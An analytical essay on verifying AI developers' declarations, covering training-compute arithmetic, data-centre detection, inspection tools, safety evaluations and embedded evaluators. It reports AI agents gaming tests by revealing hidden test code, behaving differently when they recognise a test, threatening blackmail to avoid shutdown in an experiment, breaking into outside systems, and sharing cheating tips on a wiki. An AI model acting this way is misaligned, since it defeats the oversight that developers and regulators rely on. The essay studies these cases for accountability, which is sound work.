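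American states are using their general powers too. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 1 October as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The announcement doesn't cite SB 53, so it is unclear whether he thinks that law required OpenAI to report the incident. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). The next day California recommended further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, to close what it called a federal "gap" (Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

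### Reports to an international body

No international body appears to receive verified reports from states on AI training. The nearest equivalent is the European Commission, but it receives reports from companies, not states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. One system it describes, still under discussion, would have developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model.

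If governments agreed to report on AI training, companies would supply the figures and states would pass them on, so errors could enter at either stage. A company might leave out some of its training, deliberately or because it kept poor records. The government might then copy the false figure in good faith, as some African education ministries may have done with school enrolment, or change it. Training for military AI is an obvious omission, since the AI Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes. If companies left out a tenth of their compute and the government left out a tenth of what they reported, the international body would receive 81 percent of the true total. Comparing the companies' reports with the government's total would reveal the government's omission but not the companies'.

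Reporting in the United States would have an extra stage, because companies now report to individual states. California is allowed but not required to forward incident reports to the federal government. Neither California's law nor New York's requires companies to report how much compute they used.

A government might also want the same false figure as its companies, especially if an agreement limited training and the country had only a few leading developers. The Soviet fisheries ministry was in this position when it compiled the catch figures for its own whaling fleets. An agreement could make the state liable for its companies' errors, as the EU did when it made Spain pay for Valencia's false accounts. But the government would then have a reason to keep quiet about any error it found after sending the figures.

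## Checking a declared training run

An inspector who knows a few facts about a training run can recalculate its compute and compare the result with the developer's declaration. The calculation multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory or from other chips. *Estimation*, a guide to how the research organisation Epoch AI estimates the compute behind AI models, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50 percent.

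Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. Each chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds, so the run takes

100,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × (7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about three times the threshold in the California and New York laws.

Electricity use provides a second check. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, giving about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The 100,000 chips would draw 140 megawatts and use about 300 gigawatt-hours in 90 days.

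### Large gaps and moderate ones

If the company declares only 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the inspector has confirmed the number of chips and the dates, the declaration implies a utilisation of 26 percent, which is low but possible. The table shows what other declarations would imply.

| Declared compute (FLOP) | Implied utilisation, 16-bit numbers | Implied utilisation, 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 40% | 20% |
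| 2 × 10²⁶ | 26% | 13% |
| 1 × 10²⁶ | 13% | 6.5% |
| 0.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.9% | 2.0% |

A declaration of 0.3 × 10²⁶ would need a very good explanation. Like the comparison of coal supplied with coal burned, the calculation reveals large discrepancies but does not resolve moderate ones.

The last column matters because an H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which are more precise. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most leading developers' training runs now seem to use 8-bit numbers. If the example run used them at 40 percent utilisation, its true compute would be 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a declaration of 2 × 10²⁶ would leave out two-thirds of it. To be as easy to test as North Korea's, a declaration therefore has to state the number format, the chips and the dates as well as the total.

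Two honest developers could also report different totals for the same run. During training, chips often repeat an operation because that is quicker than fetching the stored result from memory. One might count the repeats and the other might leave them out, so a reporting rule has to specify whether to count them.

Electricity readings are better for checking how many chips ran, and for how many hours, than how hard they worked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, notes that utilisation can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. It finds no simple way to work out utilisation from power use, which also depends on the type of operation, the amount of data moved and the cooling. If a company declared 50,000 chips but its building used enough electricity for 100,000, it would have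 to explain the difference. Even this check has a margin of error, because large AI data centres use on average only 60 to 80 percent of the power they are built for, according to Epoch AI.

An inspector with access to the model's design can avoid guessing the utilisation. For the usual kind of language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and learning from the result takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters that goes once through 100 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). If the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the details. A regulator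 could use both methods and ask questions if the results differed widely.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can observe chip sales, buildings, power supplies and cooling equipment. Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, building permits and satellite images, and recognises them by their cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates the power of the computers:

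computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch's staff then use the power and what is known about the owner's chip purchases to estimate the number and type of chips.

At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Most estimates are rougher. Epoch expects 80 percent of its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and it used some of the same data both to adjust its cooling model and to test it. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it once mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite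 Imagery* says that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes its estimates harder for others to repeat.

Epoch AI put the coverage of these estimates at 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The largest site it lists is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates the site's computer power at 1,246 megawatts and its speed as equal to that of 1.475 million H100s.

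At 40 percent utilisation with 8-bit numbers, a site that large could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a day. An outsider can therefore show that the site could train a model above the legal thresholds, but not that it did. The same chips can train a model, run experiments or answer users' questions, and these uses look much alike from outside the building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which covers the whole Omaha site, estimates its power at 237 megawatts but marks its user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

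A company's total chip use also gives little information about a single run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving users. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to the final training of models it released. If that share also held in 2025, final training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's total compute. The uncertainty about that total is much larger than 5 percent, even though OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its capacity over time in electrical power. Its capacity at the end of 2025 was equal to somewhere between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100s.

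### Few public figures

Developers of closed models (those not released for download) seldom publish the details needed for these calculations, so there are few public compute estimates for the closed models of 2026. Across all years, Epoch AI has recorded the number of training chips for only 860 of the 3,731 models in its database.

Where details are missing, Epoch AI can compare a model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. But a developer with better training methods could get the same scores with less compute, so this is weak evidence against a declaration. Second-hand reports are not much better. Epoch used them to estimate the training compute of GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, and says the estimate could be 31 times too high or too low. With the same margin, an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP would range from about 3 × 10²⁴, well below the EU's threshold, to 3 ×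 10²⁷, well above the American ones.

Digit tests won't help much either. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Thirty figures are too few for a digit test and would probably cover too narrow a range. Bunching just below a threshold could be a sign of false reporting, but a company may also legally train a smaller model to stay under it. With so few reports, a regulator would do better to examine each one.

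### Verifying declared work

Several proposals published in 2025 and 2026 would give inspectors access that outsiders lack. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must verify both that declared work happened as described and followed the rules, and that no large-scale work went undeclared, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Checking only the declared work would not show whether the declaration was complete.

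The RAND paper describes six "layers" of verification, each meant to cover both tasks independently of the others. Three use equipment:

- security features inside AI chips, which would keep a record of what the chips did
- network taps, which would copy a sample of the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use

The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, which rely on people. Hundreds of people usually work on a leading model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Many of these people would know if a declaration was badly wrong, although AI may reduce the number a project needs.

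One way to verify a declared run is to repeat parts of it. The developer would save intermediate versions of the model during training. An inspector would pick some stretches of training at random, rerun them on trusted computers and check whether the results roughly matched. Repeating 1 percent of the example run would occupy 1,000 H100s for 90 days. The two sides would first need computers they both trusted and a way to run the check without revealing the developer's code or model weights. Baker and colleagues want further tests, because an approximate match does not by itself prove that the developer did the original work.

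### Finding undeclared work

At a known data centre, inspectors could compare how many hours the chips ran with how many the declared work should have taken. The 100,000 chips in the example ran for 216 million chip-hours. If an inspector assumes 40 percent utilisation, a declared total of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP accounts for about 140 million chip-hours, leaving 76 million unexplained.

An honest but inefficient developer would fail this test too. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help the developer reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. That might work between friendly countries, but a government may hesitate to help a rival train AI more efficiently. Inspectors could also compare power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce, but this needs better models of how chips behave than they now have.

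*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a check at the data centre's connection to the outside world. Inspectors would record a coded, time-stamped summary of all traffic in and out, and the developer would later have to show that its declared work matched that record. Inspectors would not need to put a monitor on every chip. The proposal does not cover undeclared data centres.

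Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and consider hidden data centres the hardest part of the problem. They judge that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. In the test behind that figure, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that the limit rests on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

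Whether this is good enough depends on the threshold. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take between five and ten months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on the number format, but less than a month to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Four of the eight proposals limit training compute, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Better algorithms will reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous model, so a limit may have to fall over time, which would make enforcement harder.

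If chips were tracked from the factory, inspectors would rely less on satellites. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and their memory, so inspectors would have few factories to watch. Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it. If a chip is missing from the register and its work is missing from the declarations, the two totals will still agree, as they did when unregistered Chinese mines sold coal to unregistered factories.

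### Which tools exist

The table draws mainly on Baker and colleagues and on MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 account of a paper by two MIRI researchers. The institute favours an international agreement to prevent the building of dangerously powerful AI.

| Tool | What it could check | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who visit data centres and count chips | Declared sites | Usable now if governments allow access |
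| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Declared and undeclared work | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Declared and undeclared work | Long used in arms control, but hard for other countries to verify |
| Satellite images, permits and sales records | Large undeclared sites | In use, but only a supplement |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Declared work | Needs trusted computers and further tests |
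| Network taps and power sensors | Declared work, and undeclared work at known sites | Need suitable devices and methods of analysis |
| Security features in chips | Declared and undeclared work | Limited versions exist, but probably not secure enough for use between rival states |
| Chips that report their location | Undeclared sites | Need better protection against tampering |

The tools that are ready now mostly establish where chips are, and most of the tools for showing what the chips did are unfinished. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations, but could after five years of serious effort. Its scheme would put simple monitoring devices in data centres and send sensitive calculations to a separate data centre that all sides had checked.

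The agreement between these proposals is weaker evidence than it seems, because their authors overlap. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the RAND and Oxford reports, and Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the paper that MIRI summarises, also contributed to the Oxford report. The proposals' forecasts are expert judgements about equipment, most of which has not been built or tested against a determined opponent.

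Delay also adds to the work. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise checks might require a sensor or network tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continued for the five years that the Oxford report allows, the chips sold each quarter would have about 100 times the total computing power of those sold in a quarter today.

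## Checking AI safety claims

Even an exact count of a model's training compute would not show whether the model is safe. Developers also make claims about what a model can do, such as whether it could carry out a serious cyberattack, and what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives users. These claims are harder to check than a whale catch. The crew and anyone else on deck could see that a humpback had been killed, but even a developer has to run tests to learn what its model can do or tends to do. The findings depend on the test, the testers' effort and how they score the results.

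The developer may not know the truth either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers struggle to verify many properties of their leading models, because methods for studying a model's inner workings are still inadequate. Test results also may not carry over to ordinary use. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that testing whole systems or groups of agents, rather than a single model, adds many more sources of variation.

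### One model, three scores

In June 2026, METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes in half of its attempts (METR 2026). The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks it hid code in trial submissions to reveal the tests that would determine its score. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

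| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three legitimately, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the testers drop those four tasks, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The choice of how to count cheating had an especially large effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because METR has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

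Each rule has some merit. A model that copies a hidden answer has not shown that it can do the work, but it might have succeeded if it had tried. Someone worried about cyberattacks may also regard finding the hidden answer as a dangerous skill in itself. A developer could want the error to go in either direction, because a low figure makes a model look safer and a high one impresses customers. Soviet whaling officials, by contrast, wanted to report as few humpbacks as possible.

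METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The outside check therefore depended to some extent on the developer's own figures.

A 2025 dispute over an OpenAI result concerned the conditions of the test rather than the counting. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. When Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025, the model solved about 10 percent. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have let the model use more computing power, and the two tests also used different selections of problems. OpenAI staff said that they had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's original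 results had included a lower score close to Epoch AI's, but the headlines reported the higher one.

That same month, Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the released version ranked far lower. Meta pointed out that it had labelled the entry as experimental, and it denied training the model on test questions. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Both companies' scores seem to have been real, but they would have misled a reader who assumed they described the released product.

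### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British evaluator, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly in tests. The training reduced the rate of such covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Covert actions fell when the researchers made the model more aware of this and rose when they made it less aware. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

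Suppose a model recognises nine in ten tests as tests, and misbehaves in 1 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Testers will measure a rate of 1.9 percent, but the rate could be 10 percent in ordinary use, where the model sees no sign of a test. Whaling crews caused the same problem when they cut up forbidden whales while the observer was off the deck.

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. It found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. A clean result may therefore mean either that a model is safe or that it hides its misbehaviour well.

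Tests can also exaggerate danger. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, criticised tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers' wishes. In 2025 it found that many of them relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, and that people often read too much into the results. In one Anthropic experiment, a model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to stop him from shutting it down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options. They defended this as a way of showing people the risks. The experiment is some evidence of what the model can do, but very little evidence of how often it would do it.

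### Incidents that became public late

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using documents released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

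Australia's government thus waited up to 54 days while OpenAI apparently did not know, and at least 29 more after it found out. Only the second delay was the company's choice. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He apologised and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), said the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email.

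Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May during a test by Irregular, an outside security firm. Irregular had given a fictional target the name of a real company and accidentally left the test connected to the internet. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public source in the other two. Irregular said it notified the developers in late July. Google did not disclose the incidents until the Wall Street Journal asked about them in mid-September, according to *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026).

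Google said it had contacted the affected companies and that the model had stopped each time it detected that the systems were real. It argued that nobody had been harmed and, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), that its safety checks had worked. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company rewards people for finding security flaws. The comparison is generous, because a company that offers a bounty has invited people to look for flaws. Jack Cable, who runs an AI security company, objected that models were exceeding their limits and carrying out real attacks.

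A third case comes closer to concealment. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, traced more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

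OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report. If OpenAI reported promptly, it kept the incident from the public but not from its regulator.

People also disputed how OpenAI described the July attack on Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thanked Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked, for its "partnership". *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who called the announcement a masterclass in marketing that played down what had happened. In a later summary, OpenAI said more directly that the models had communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited security flaws and entered other organisations' systems.

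These cases involve different failings. Irregular's internet connection was a mistake, OpenAI's notice to Australia was late, and Google decided that it had nothing to announce. Insiders allege deliberate suppression only in the wiki case, and the company disputes part of their account. None of these cases provides proof that a safety report was falsified, comparable to the European Commission's proof against Greece's accounting office.

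### What developers and testers volunteered

Developers have also published a good deal that embarrassed them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects accounts of agents misbehaving outside tests designed to provoke misbehavior. Of these incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared two more anonymously. Anthropic's large share may mean that its models misbehaved more, that it looked harder or that it published more of what it found. A count of disclosed incidents can therefore make the most open company look the most dangerous.

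On 16 September 2026, soon after the wiki story, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a procedure for disclosing such behaviour, along with six reports. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that failed to find some earnings figures, invented them and presented them as data from the source. Another model altered the summaries it used to continue its own work, and OpenAI found 27 instances. A developer that relies on such summaries could unknowingly pass on a false account.

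Any OpenAI employee may now propose an incident for publication, though technical staff decide. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports targets of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a little more work. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed deadline. The Medicare breach would probably have fallen into this group, so the new procedure might not have sped up that notice.

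Some of the reports were also old. One described a test in October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI warned that individual reports do not show how often models misbehave.

Outside testers found problems that the developers might have missed. METR documented GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on its tasks, and Irregular told Google about the Gemini intrusions. In August 2026 OpenAI described two incidents in outside tests of its models, one at Irregular and one, as Willison (2026) notes, at the UK AI Security Institute, which published its own account. Testers can therefore cause incidents as well as detect them, so they too can have something to hide or disclose.

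### The argument from past cases

The case for independent checks on AI developers has three premises.

1. Reporters with much to gain from a false report sometimes make one.
2. Checkers who depend on those reporters tend to miss or tolerate it.
3. AI safety reporting combines a strong motive with dependent checkers.

If these are true, governments need some evidence that the developer does not control.

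Soviet whaling, the Greek deficit and Gavi's vaccination payments support the first premise, but only with the word "sometimes" in it. Eight of the 51 countries that Gavi paid reported too small an increase in vaccinations, which lost them money. The Chinese coal figures show that large errors can also occur without a motive.

The second premise covers two kinds of dependence. Soviet inspectors' bonuses depended on the fleets, which gave the inspectors a reason not to look. Observers from a trading partner had a milder version of the same problem. Eurostat's staff had no stake in a low Greek deficit, but they depended on Greece for the data. Paying a checker from another source removes the reason not to look, but it doesn't give the checker an independent source of data.

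AI evaluators face at least the second. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate on terms it set. The researchers had a few days at OpenAI's offices, covered roughly the week of the breach and did not examine a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Fortune that such groups must weigh how hard they can press a company without losing access to it. A confidentiality agreement covered METR's June evaluation, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

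Even so, METR published its finding that OpenAI's model cheated more than any other public model it had tested in that way, so its dependence evidently did not stop it from publishing. A favourable safety result lets a company release a model sooner, but a company also has its own reasons to find out that a model is dangerous. The premises hold as tendencies, which justifies checking the reports but not assuming that any of them is false.

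### Four objections

Known frauds are a biased sample and so a poor guide to how common falsification is. This bias matters less to the argument above, which needs only evidence that incentives and weak checks change what people report. Lim and colleagues tested that across 193 countries, not just those already suspected of cheating. The same uncertainty applies to AI, where METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies failed to report or notice.

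Companies also differ from states in that a prosecutor can subpoena them, their staff can resign and speak publicly, and outsiders can test any model they sell. ETV Bharat noted that Anthropic reported a fourth hacking incident after a researcher resigned over safety. Several developers also used the same testing firm, so Google probably found it harder to stay silent once three of them had disclosed their incidents. But outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, such as the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

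AI is also harder to inspect than chemical weapons in other ways. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin, a nerve gas, has no civilian use, while the same chips can be used to train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance is present. The rules for chemical inspections, in force since 1997, still largely work, but AI changes so fast that its inspectors would need to revise their rules continually.

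Access for outsiders could expose model weights, customers' data or security flaws. This risk is serious, and METR itself considers it reasonable for a developer to check a report for secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a partial remedy in which a test runs on protected chips, so that the evaluator never sees the model, the developer never sees the questions, and both learn only the result. The board doubts that this would withstand a determined state. The method also works only for tests that the two sides can agree on beforehand, so it would not help an investigator who wants to read staff messages after an incident.

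Finally, an audit can become a formality. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, and anything they had no time to read would go unchecked.

How much a small team can find depends on how it chooses what to read. If one agent run in 1,000 contains a serious incident, examiners who read 500 runs at random have a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one. If they read 3,000, the chance is 95 percent. These figures don't apply if the company picks the runs, so a team of six that chooses its own sample may learn more than a team of sixty that reads what the company provides.

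### Who appoints and pays the checker

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers this access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The researchers have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

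Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike a bank, though, Anthropic chose its own inspector, METR. If Anthropic can also end the arrangement when it likes, METR has a reason to be careful about criticizing the company, even if it can publish freely.

Accenture, a consulting firm, was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for its work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet. Accenture could lose a fee and a commercial partnership if Anthropic is unhappy, so its position is closer to that of the Soviet inspectors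 than METR's is. Anthropic has also discussed trials with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

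One claim Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. A single record could disprove this, but finding no such record in a sample would not prove it. Apollo's result will therefore be more informative if Apollo can search the records freely and publishes how many it read.

A government could appoint the evaluators itself and charge the developers, much as New York will charge them for its new AI office, but it would struggle to hire enough evaluators. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who hopes to work for one of those companies later may also hesitate to offend it.

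Developers could also share raw records, such as full test transcripts, along with their conclusions. Several checkers could then examine the same material, so it would matter less who appointed any one of them. A sceptic with METR's transcripts, for example, could recount GPT-5.6 Sol's successes under a different rule. The whale passports in Tormosov's potato cellar were similarly valuable because they predated the falsified totals.

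The developer still decides which records exist and how long to keep them. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the Hugging Face review to a plane crash inquiry that starts after someone has destroyed the wreckage. Records may also become less informative. OpenAI found that its Astra model's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Few nonprofits could afford to search records on the scale that OpenAI did. It was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 chips to search about 50 petabytes of past data for incidents.

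Whistleblowers can report a violation without waiting for a scheduled inspection, and they may know about records that a company has not shared. Baker and colleagues point out that a whistleblower programme's success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They favour narrow, confidential channels, which would also protect legitimate secrets.

The company still pays the whistleblower's salary. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for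 messages to evaluators. Embedded evaluators depend on conversations with staff, so fear of dismissal could weaken their work as well as whistleblowing.
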